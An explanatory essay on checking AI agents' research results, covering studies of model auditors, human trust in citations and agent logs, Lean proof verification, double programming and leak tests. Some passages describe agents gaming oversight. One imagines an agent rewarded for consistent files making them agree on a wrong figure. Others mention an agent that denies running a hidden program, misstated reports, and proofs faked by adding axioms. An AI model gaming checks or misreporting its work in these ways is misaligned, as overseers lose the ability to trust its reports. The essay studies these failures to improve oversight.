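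Having the auditor read the code again doesn't necessarily make a pass more convincing. Dong also tested auditors on short general-purpose programs with bugs that an initial set of tests had missed. After eight readings, the auditor had flagged 30.0 percent of the faulty programs and 16.0 percent of the correct ones. Twenty readings by three models flagged 48.2 percent of the faulty programs and 36.0 percent of the correct ones. The extra readings caught more bugs but also raised so many more false alarms that the likelihood ratio of a pass stayed at about 1.2.

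In many cases the auditor could not have known what the program should do. Of 57 faulty programs that none of the 20 readings flagged, two AI raters judged that 44 had failed on behaviour the instructions never settled. Similarly, if nobody told the hospital's agent whether a planned return for chemotherapy counts as a readmission, the auditor could read every line of the code and still not know whether the agent had counted correctly.

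### Mistakes in the data

The last study used 280 small tables of scientific measurements, such as the strength of concrete and the output of a power plant. Half of the tables had a planted fault. A fixed program, the validator, checked each table against rules based on the table's documentation, such as the range of values allowed in a column. The model auditor read the same tables and documentation.

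| Check | Faulty tables flagged (of 140) | Clean tables flagged (of 140) | Likelihood ratio of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validator | 92 | 0 | 2.9 |
| Model auditor | 65 | 4 | 1.8 |
| Both together | 112 | 4 | 4.9 |

The two worked better together because they caught different faults. The validator was good at finding duplicated rows and impossible negative values. The auditor found some mixed units and swapped columns that broke none of the validator's rules. In one table of superconductors, it flagged an average radius of 1.6 as impossible for three atoms whose radii spanned a range of 135 picometres. The cell had apparently been converted to another unit, which was the planted fault.

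Neither check flagged any of the 20 tables in which the study had shuffled the values to be predicted among 30 percent of the rows. Every value in these tables is plausible, and the shuffled column has the same average as before. To find the fault, the auditor would have had to test whether, for example, the strength of each concrete sample still fitted its ingredients. If the hospital's export had attached some patients' outcomes to the wrong admissions, an auditor that only read the file would probably miss that too.

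The choice of model also mattered. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, flagged 67 of the 140 clean tables. In at least 48 of those 67, it made a claim that the file contradicted, such as the wrong number of rows.

Dong's project itself made a consistent error in another of its experiments, where auditors read the wrong program 384 times. Automatic checks confirmed that the code was identical in every condition, as it should have been, but it was the wrong program. The AI agent running the study discovered the mistake only when it noticed that one program returned exactly the answer that the tests had supposedly rejected.

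## How people respond to a record they may not read

Unlike a model auditor, which reads the files it receives, a busy person may notice that an agent's report comes with a notebook and a log but open neither. The hospital's overseer might trust the 91.2 percent figure more simply because she could have checked it. Most experiments on this effect use chatbot answers to short questions, where the closest thing to a record is a list of sources or the model's written reasoning. In a few, people checked the work of agents.

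### Citations that few people checked

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. The researchers randomly gave each person answers with zero, one or five citations. Some people saw citations to web pages that a search engine had found for that answer, while others saw unrelated pages found for earlier participants' questions. Moving the mouse over a citation showed its address.

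Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. After adjusting for age, education and similar factors, citations raised trust by 0.39 points and making them random lowered it by 0.27, so trust was still about 0.13 points higher with random citations than with none. A difference this small could easily be chance, especially as the analysis treats one person's ten ratings as if they came from ten people, but the paper describes the rise in trust as holding even for random citations.

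The evidence that people seldom looked is stronger. They hovered over a citation in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had one, and 114 of the 197 people who saw citations never did so. Trust was lower when they checked, though they may have checked because they were already suspicious. The experiment didn't measure whether the answers were correct, so it can't show how much of the trust was misplaced.

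People seem to question chatbots more often in everyday use. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) studied 489,283 exchanges from real conversations. When users replied to a claim or recommendation that they could have checked, they asked for support or disputed it 28.7 percent of the time. But a user who asks "are you sure?" is asking the same model that made the claim. The saved conversations don't show whether anyone clicked a link, and many answers had none. About 32 percent of the answers appealed to research, experts or some other authority, while 1.33 percent contained a written web address.

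### Right and wrong answers

Higher trust is useful if people accept more right answers without accepting more wrong ones. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) tested this on 308 people with factual questions that most people get wrong, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. The researchers prepared a right and a wrong chatbot answer to each question, and showed answers with an explanation, with three links to real and relevant web pages, with both, or with neither.

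Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high-school graduates problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Most participants couldn't solve them, so they had to judge a language model's answer from whatever came with it. Half of the answers were wrong.

In the table, the last column treats a person's acceptance as a check on the answer and gives its likelihood ratio.

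| Experiment | Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Fostering Appropriate Reliance* | Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 0.9 |
| | Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 0.9 |
| | Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 1.1 |
| | Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 1.0 |
| Palod and colleagues | Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 1.1 |
| | Model's written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 1.4 |
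| | Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 1.3 |
| | Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 1.4 |

Showing sources cut people's acceptance of wrong answers from 78.2 to 68.2 percent. This is good evidence that a record can reduce reliance on wrong results, even though people clicked a source in only about 28 percent of cases. Forty-five participants said they had gone against the chatbot when its sources contradicted it. But adding an explanation undid most of the benefit. When the chatbot was wrong, people who saw sources were also more confident in their final answers (5.43 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.92 without them), although most of those answers were wrong too.

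Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One answered yes to the question about Brazil, then gave its population as 213 million out of 430 million. People did better on these than on wrong answers whose explanations were consistent. Readers can catch a contradiction but miss a consistent error, as can a program that compares files.

Palod and colleagues conclude that written reasoning makes people accept more answers, whether or not the answers are right. Their figures don't support this for wrong answers, which people accepted 54 percent of the time with or without the reasoning. The conclusion fits the results for people shown a one-sided argument better. People shown both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers, but each group had only 25 people, and the drop from 54.2 to 46.9 percent amounts to about seven answers.

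There is still reason for caution about written reasoning. When participants found it helpful, they accepted 86.7 percent of the answers, and 43.9 percent of the accepted answers were wrong. The reasoning can also leave out what matters, as it did in Google's training run.

### People watching an agent's steps

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the hospital's situation, although its agent did tasks on the web instead of research. The agent lists its steps and takes screenshots as it works. Each of the paper's three studies had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

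In one task in the first study, participants used the agent to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of the six participants noticed. In another task, a participant read in the agent's log that three items had been added to a shopping cart and believed it, but the cart contained only two.

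The second study compared ways of summarising the log. Participants recognised 39 percent of wrong results when they had a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65 percent when they had a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between displays, so the format may not explain the whole gap. People who accepted a wrong result often explained that the process looked reasonable, or that they might have done the same.

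The third study combined the list with the full log and compared this display with the ordinary one. Participants judged 48 finished tasks with each display, and half of the tasks had wrong results. They judged 35 tasks correctly with the ordinary display (72.9 percent) and 37 with the new one (77.1 percent).

The published averages imply that people accepted 11 of the 24 wrong results with either display. The small gain in accuracy with the new display came from rejecting fewer right results. Average confidence in the 11 mistaken acceptances rose from 3.64 to 4.82 out of seven. The number of judgements is small, but this is some evidence that a better display can raise confidence more than accuracy.

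The new display ticked each requirement that the agent had logged as met, even if the log was wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that these ticks contributed to the higher confidence. Participants also tended to check the arithmetic and compare the text with the screenshots, while missing errors elsewhere. With the ordinary display, they still accepted right results more often than wrong ones (22 of 24 against 11 of 24), a likelihood ratio of 2. At that ratio, a participant's acceptance would raise an overseer's confidence in a result from 60 to 75 percent.

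Those participants had set aside an hour to look for mistakes, and people at work may look less closely. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews in which 17 developers described spot-checking their agents' work instead of reviewing everything. It also cites a study of four software engineers whose attention declined as a task went on.

Other displays have helped people find errors. In *From Watching to Steering* (2026), 20 people examined records of real coding sessions and located errors faster and more accurately with the paper's own structured display than with a coding agent's usual logs. DiscoveryAgent's reviewers also found more planted errors when they had the agent's saved steps and a model auditor. But in these studies the researchers asked people to look for problems, so the results can't show whether a clearer record makes anyone more likely to open it.

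### Where analysts look first

An older experiment studied data analysis, which is closer to the hospital agent's work. In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, Gu, Shang and colleagues (2023) watched 22 people with data-analysis experience check analyses by OpenAI's Code Interpreter. The analysts could see the AI's explanation, its code, the original data and a table for each intermediate step. They made 52 checks, 39 of them on analyses that contained a mistake.

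In 41 of the 52 checks, analysts started by reading the AI's explanation or code to see what it had done. They often moved on to the data only after something looked wrong. Gu and colleagues don't report how many mistakes the analysts found, but they list the steps in every check, including whether the analyst noticed a possible problem.

| The AI's mistake | Checks | No problem noticed |
|---|---|---|
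| Misunderstood the question | 10 | 5 |
| Calculated incorrectly | 10 | 4 |
| Misunderstood the data | 14 | 1 |
| Both calculation and data | 5 | 1 |

These counts are small, and the analysts may have missed more than the table shows, because someone who noticed a problem didn't always find the real mistake. The pattern still makes sense, because some mistakes are visible in the data. When the AI listed the best-rated Nivea products and left out the ones sold as "Nivea Men", analysts could see the missing products there. A misunderstood question leaves no such trace, since the data can be fine and the code can do what the explanation describes.

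One question asked how many items bought in November had been returned. The intended answer was the number of different products, but the AI counted units. An analyst used the AI's explanation and code to work out what the answer should be, repeated the AI's misunderstanding, and approved the result because it matched. It would have been safer for the analyst to write down what the question meant before reading the AI's explanation and code.

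### What a rerun certificate promises

Some institutions rerun code so that readers don't have to. In CODECHECK, a volunteer runs the code behind a scientific paper and issues a "certificate of executable computation" if it works. The volunteers record problems but don't investigate or fix them. 4TU.ResearchData (2025), a participating Dutch research archive, states both that the process increases trust and that its goal is not to validate scientific correctness or the quality of the code.

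According to CODECHECK's slides, peer reviewers are responsible for judging the validity of the code and the choice of method. But a 2026 CODECHECK talk lists, as a benefit to reviewers, that they can look at the certificate instead of checking the code themselves. If CODECHECK's volunteers leave correctness to the reviewers and the reviewers rely on the certificate, nobody may have checked whether the code is right.

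A CODECHECK poster suggests reproducing one figure from the paper as the minimum for passing, and acknowledges that an author could cheat by putting a finished image in the code. The poster argues that others should easily discover this because the code is public, but that depends on someone reading the code.

The American Economic Association (AEA) has a stricter check for its journals. According to the Labor Dynamics Institute's *AEA Jira workflow*, a manual for the people who do the reruns, every table and figure should match the manuscript to the last decimal unless the authors have explained why it won't. The AEA's *Data and Code Availability Policy* lists what the check assesses, including whether the software, data and code are available, how clear the code is, and how much time and computing power a rerun needs, but not whether the analysis is correct. If the conditions for a rerun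 aren't met, the AEA Data Editor's *Guidance on testing replicability of code* allows for inspecting the code visually or asking someone else to run it.

It is less clear whether readers understand these limits. The nearest evidence comes from studies of badges that journals award for practices such as sharing data. *Do Open-Science Badges Increase Trust in Scientists* (2022) describes experiments with 270 student teachers, 250 social scientists and 257 members of the public. Badges affected trust in all three groups, but the public trusted a paper with a badge no more than one where badges weren't mentioned. *Trust in (open) science* (2025), a conference talk, notes that open practices did not affect people's trust in specific studies in experiments. Trust is also an indirect measure of understanding, because a reader could trust a badge while knowing that it only means the data are available.

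### Rewarding agents for files that agree

If overseers prefer reports they can trace, developers have a reason to train agents to produce them. Such training could reward agreement between files even when the files contain the same error. This is an argument about incentives, not an experimental finding.

Suppose an agent writes 100 reports and 60 are right. Of the 40 wrong ones, 28 agree with their own files and 12 contradict them. A developer starts rewarding the agent whenever a report, its log and its results agree. The agent could respond by correcting the 12 contradictory reports, or by changing the files to agree on the wrong figure.

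| | Reports that pass | Right reports among them |
|---|---|---|
| Before the reward | 88 | 60 (68%) |
| Agent corrects the 12 | 100 | 72 (72%) |
| Agent makes the 12 agree on a wrong figure | 100 | 60 (60%) |

The agent earns the same reward either way, and a pass no longer tells the overseer anything.

The reward might still help. If most contradictions are misattributed numbers, an agent can often remove them most easily by copying the correct figure from the results file. It also has fewer ways to cheat if it can't edit its logs. But the reward gives it no reason to look for a leak between the training and test data, since fixing the leak wouldn't improve its score.

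Similarly, an overseer may catch fewer errors when records become clearer, because she may open fewer of them. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the hospital's overseer opens 40 percent of her agent's records and finds half of the errors in them, so she catches 20 percent of all errors. Clearer records help her find three-quarters of the errors in the ones she opens. If they also reassure her so much that she opens only 20 percent of them, she will catch 15 percent of all errors. To catch as many as before, she would have to open about 27 percent of the records.

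## Checks that test the result and not only the record

The overseer needs a check that a wrong result can fail even when the code, log and report agree, because clearer records won't help her catch an error that all three share. A few kinds of result have such a check built in.

### Factors that anyone can multiply

RSA encryption relies on the difficulty of splitting a large number into its two prime factors. In September 2026, Stephen Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to factor RSA-896, a challenge number with 270 digits. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that the search took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, the work one graphics chip could do in 30 years.

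*RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) lists two factors of 135 digits each, and any computer can check them in a fraction of a second by multiplying them. A reader can check the last three digits by hand. The factors end in 919 and 489, 919 × 489 is 449,391, and the number RSA-896 also ends in 391. The full multiplication would be just as convincing if Claude had written terrible software and Weis had lost every log. An agent also couldn't pass the check by repeatedly trying wrong factors, because no wrong pair gives the right product.

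The record still matters for claims about how Weis got the answer. The product of the factors doesn't show that Claude helped or that the search took ten days. It also doesn't show what the result means for the longer keys people use today. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, argues that 2,048-bit keys are still out of reach of ordinary computers. That conclusion depends on how the computation needed for factoring grows with key length.

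### Proofs that a program checks step by step

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs. A program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier steps or from a short list of axioms. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Claude. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of the zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers.

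The proof has 17 million lines, too many for anyone to read. But the maintainers of Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026), after dozens of people had compiled the code and got the same output file.

That rerun is strong evidence because rerunning a Lean proof tests every step, so a proof with a false step fails each time. Rerunning the hospital's notebook only repeats a calculation, without testing whether it was the right one.

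Rubinstein (2026) describes such a check in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. He compiled all 175,187 files and listed the axioms behind the main theorems, since an agent could otherwise "prove" a theorem by adding it as an axiom. He found only Lean's three standard axioms. He then ran every file through Lean's kernel again, and it accepted the proof. So did a second kernel, written separately by other programmers, which checked the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems that the result depends on.

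The second kernel guards against bugs in the first. Xena's guide *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) mentions a past Lean bug that undermined its guarantee. For the Riemann proof, the Lean and Mathlib communities relied on several checkers, two of which have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof. They ran the checks on an exported copy so malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere.

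A checker can also fail for reasons other than an error in the proof. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that two older checkers declined the proof because they didn't support one of its constructions. Another reached its step limit on five files but passed them once he raised the limit. His fastest check took less than four minutes but needed a machine with about 50 gigabytes of memory.

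People can be sure that the hypothesis is true before they understand why. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide to the argument, but it still relies on 13 intermediate claims that it doesn't prove.

### The lines a person still has to read

The kernel checks that a proof establishes a formal statement. As *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) points out, it does not check that the statement means what people intended. In ordinary notation, Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis is:

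If ζ(s) = 0, s is not a negative even integer, and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is ½.

Here s can be any complex number except 1. ζ has no value at 1, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one, and the condition s ≠ 1 excludes it. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) recount in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* that their first formal statement left the condition out. If the assigned value had been 0, s = 1 would have been a counterexample, and the Lean statement of the Riemann hypothesis would have been trivially false. The omission was harmless because the value is about −0.977, according to *The Twenty Lines*, a web page by Artificial Wasteland that goes through the statement clause by clause. By the page's count, a person has to read about 20 lines before trusting the release.

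A false statement is likely to be noticed, because nobody can prove it. Xena's example is a version of Fermat's last theorem that allows zero. It is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so no proof of it would compile. A statement that is true but easier to prove than the intended one is more dangerous. Of 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did, but a reader who heard that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume so.

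Experts make these mistakes too. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues wrote 50 formal statements by hand over ten months and reviewed each one in depth. AI models then audited the statements and found errors in 11. In seven others, the models found that the published theorem itself lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one. The error rate can be higher in older collections, such as one widely used benchmark in which about 40 percent of the formal statements contained an error (*miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, 2025).

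A second reading by people helps but can miss errors. In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), the majority of human reviewers accepted at least three formal statements that Lean later showed to be unfaithful. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of open problems, also uses occasional attempts by AI systems as a check, because an unexpected solution may reveal a faulty statement. The Riemann hypothesis is a safer case than most, since specialists had vetted Mathlib's definition before the proof existed and two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement.

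The hospital's result can't be proved this way, because whether a model gets 91 percent of admissions right is a fact about patients and doesn't follow from axioms. The overseer has to settle for tests that wrong results often fail.

### A second program from the same instructions

She could give a second agent the question, the data and the required method, but not the first agent's code. Suppose the task is to measure accuracy on patients the model has never seen. The first agent split the admissions at random and got 0.912, while the second keeps each patient's admissions together and gets 0.868. She couldn't tell from the numbers alone which is right, but she would find the leak by comparing the two programs.

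Drug companies check the results of clinical trials with a method called double programming. Two programmers separately turn the trial's analysis plan into code, and software compares their results. The programmers then have to explain every difference. This can nearly double the programming work, so companies often reserve it for the most important results.

Agents make the second program much easier to produce, but both programs may contain the same mistakes. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 programmers each wrote the same missile-defence program. This time, coding agents using 23 models wrote the programs in three languages. The researchers then ran a million random inputs through the 48 programs that had passed an initial screening.

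On average, each program failed on 387 inputs. Taking the majority answer of three programs reduced this to 131, and 68 percent of all possible trios didn't fail at all. But if the programs had failed independently, the average for a trio would have been less than one. The researchers traced many of the shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

Using different models helps somewhat. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 224 programming problems. A majority vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44 percent of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, the share was below 30 percent.

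Better models may still make the same mistakes as each other. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked at questions with three wrong options each. When two models both answered incorrectly, they picked the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random guesses. The overlap was greater among more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

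Agreement between the agents is weaker evidence when this overlap is larger. Suppose the second agent matches a right result 80 percent of the time. If it repeats a wrong result 10 percent of the time, the likelihood ratio is 8, and agreement raises the overseer's confidence from 60 to 92 percent. If shared misconceptions lead it to repeat a wrong result 40 percent of the time, the ratio is 2, and her confidence rises only to 75 percent.

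She should also look into disagreements instead of settling them by vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer. Looking into every disagreement takes time, though, and many will be false alarms, as they were in the 85-team experiment on immigration research.

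A second program also can't correct flaws in the data or instructions that both agents were given. If the hospital's export left out patients who died, or its instructions didn't specify whether a planned return for chemotherapy counts as a readmission, the two agents could produce the same result and both be wrong.

### Data the agent has never seen

The hospital could keep some admissions where the agent can't read them, then run the finished model on them once. This is a good test of a result that is partly due to luck. If the agent tried 20 models that are all 90 percent accurate and picked the one that scored highest, at 91.2 percent, that model will still average 90 percent on new admissions.

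A small drop in accuracy is hard to detect. With 2,000 new admissions, a fall of 1.2 points could be chance, and the hospital would need 8,000 to halve the standard deviation of the measured accuracy. A leak that inflated the accuracy by four or five points would be obvious with 2,000, though.

The new admissions must also come from new patients. If the hospital sets aside admissions at random, the agent's training data will include other stays by the same people, and the test won't detect the leak. Patients who first arrive after the agent has finished are a safer test. Their records at discharge also can't contain a billing code that staff enter only after a patient returns.

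This check takes at least 30 days because the hospital has to wait to see which patients are readmitted. The hospital can use the data properly only once, because an agent that sees its score and revises the model has learned something about the test. Even an excellent score wouldn't show that phoning patients prevents readmissions.

### Known answers and shuffled labels

The overseer can also test the agent's code on a problem with a known answer. For example, the overseer could make a file of 2,000 admissions in which 100 have no follow-up record and the model is right about 1,642 of the other 1,900. Correct code would print 0.864, while code that subtracts the missing records twice would print 0.912 on every run.

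Engineers can use textbook problems in the same way. One minute after someone heats the end of the steel rod, its middle should still be at 20 °C. If a simulation gives 60 °C, engineers can tell that it is wrong without reading its equations.

Tests on synthetic data take little effort to run, but they contain only the difficulties that someone thought to include. If the overseer invents patients who each have one admission, code that splits admissions at random between the training and test sets will pass, because no patient can end up in both.

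Shuffling the labels of real data avoids part of this problem. She randomly reassigns the values in the column that records who returned, then reruns the whole analysis. The model should now do no better than chance. To test this, she pairs each admission that ended in a return with one that didn't, and counts how often the model gives the first a higher risk. By chance, it would do so for 50 percent of pairs. This is a better measure than accuracy, because a program that always predicts "no" can be 91 percent accurate. If the model ranks 70 percent of pairs correctly on several shuffles, it is getting information about the outcomes in some improper way.

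If she shuffles outcomes between single admissions, a patient's stays no longer have related outcomes. Identifying the patient then doesn't help the model, so it scores about 50 percent despite the leak. To expose the leak, she has to swap the complete outcome histories of patients with the same number of stays, because a model that identifies patients can then still beat chance.

To detect a leak, a shuffle has to come before the step that causes it. In the civil-war and cancer microbiome cases, that step was probably filling gaps or normalising values. Shuffling afterwards would separate the leaked values from the labels and make a faulty analysis look sound. Shuffling also fails to expose the hospital's billing code, because it breaks the link between the code and the outcome. Each shuffle requires a full rerun.

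### Changing the inputs

Sometimes the overseer doesn't know the right answer but does know how a given change should affect it. For example, reordering the files that the Willoughby–Hoye scripts read could change a molecule's predicted chemical shifts, although the order should have made no difference.

In the steel rod example, an engineer could check that a point five centimetres from the heated end is hotter after two minutes than after one. A simulation without the time term gives 96 °C at both times, so it fails this check.

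If the change is badly chosen, wrong programs pass the test. Suppose the engineer heats the end of the rod to 180 °C instead of 100. The end is then 160 degrees above the rod's starting temperature instead of 80, so the rise in temperature should double everywhere. In the faulty simulation, the middle reaches 100 °C instead of 60. Its rise has doubled from 40 to 80 degrees, so the simulation passes, although the middle should still be at 20 °C. These tests need only one rerun for each change, but picking a change that a wrong program would handle differently from a correct one takes some knowledge of the subject.

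### Requirements written before the run

A short program can expose the hospital's leak without an experiment by counting the patient numbers that appear in both `train.csv` and `test.csv`. If the hospital has required in advance that the count be zero, one shared patient is enough to fail the check.

Another requirement could be that the model's accuracy exceed that of a program that always predicts "no" by at least two percentage points. A model with 91.2 percent accuracy would fail if that program scored 91.0. Setting the margin beforehand stops anyone from choosing a lower one after seeing the result. Setting requirements beforehand also stops the agent from basing them on what it happened to do, as Claude Fable 5 did when it checked its experiments against its own launch list.

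It is hard to know what to require. To write a rule about patients with several admissions, someone first has to realise that such patients exist. Even a detailed list of requirements lets errors through, as Song and colleagues found with their written lists of equations.

The table below pairs each earlier failure with a check that would probably have caught it. Most of these pairings are judgements, because nobody ran the check before the error came to light. Checking the files is enough to catch some failures, but others require new data or a second analysis.

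| Failure | Check that would probably have caught it | Claim it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Agent denies that a hidden program ran | Log that the agent can't edit | The record shows what the agent ran |
| Saved notebook output comes from a cell that ran twice | Fresh rerun from top to bottom | The code gives the recorded output again |
| Report gives training accuracy as held-back accuracy | Link from each number to its labelled source | The report states the output correctly |
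| Same patients in training and test data | Count of patient numbers in both files | The code and data are what the method requires |
| Export leaves out patients who died | Comparison with the hospital's own count of admissions | The code and data are what the method requires |
| Human DNA counted as bacteria | Human sample known to contain no bacteria | The code and data are what the method requires |
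| Normalised values reveal the type of cancer | Labels shuffled before normalisation | The code and data are what the method requires |
| Civil-war outcomes leak into estimates for missing data | Outcomes shuffled before the gaps are filled | The code and data are what the method requires |
| Program reverses a sign in protein data | Second program, written without sight of the first | The code and data are what the method requires |
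| Chemical shifts depend on the order of files | Same files in a different order | The code and data are what the method requires |
| Heat simulation lacks its time term | Textbook problem with a known answer | The code and data are what the method requires |
| Agent trains a new PEGASUS instead of loading the original | Advance requirement to load the published model | The code and data are what the method requires |
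| Agent reports the best of 20 models | Large set of test data that the agent never had | The method supports the conclusion |
| Model barely beats always predicting "no" | Margin set before the run | The method supports the conclusion |
| Brain-scan teams reach opposite answers | Several independent analyses of the same data | The method supports the conclusion |
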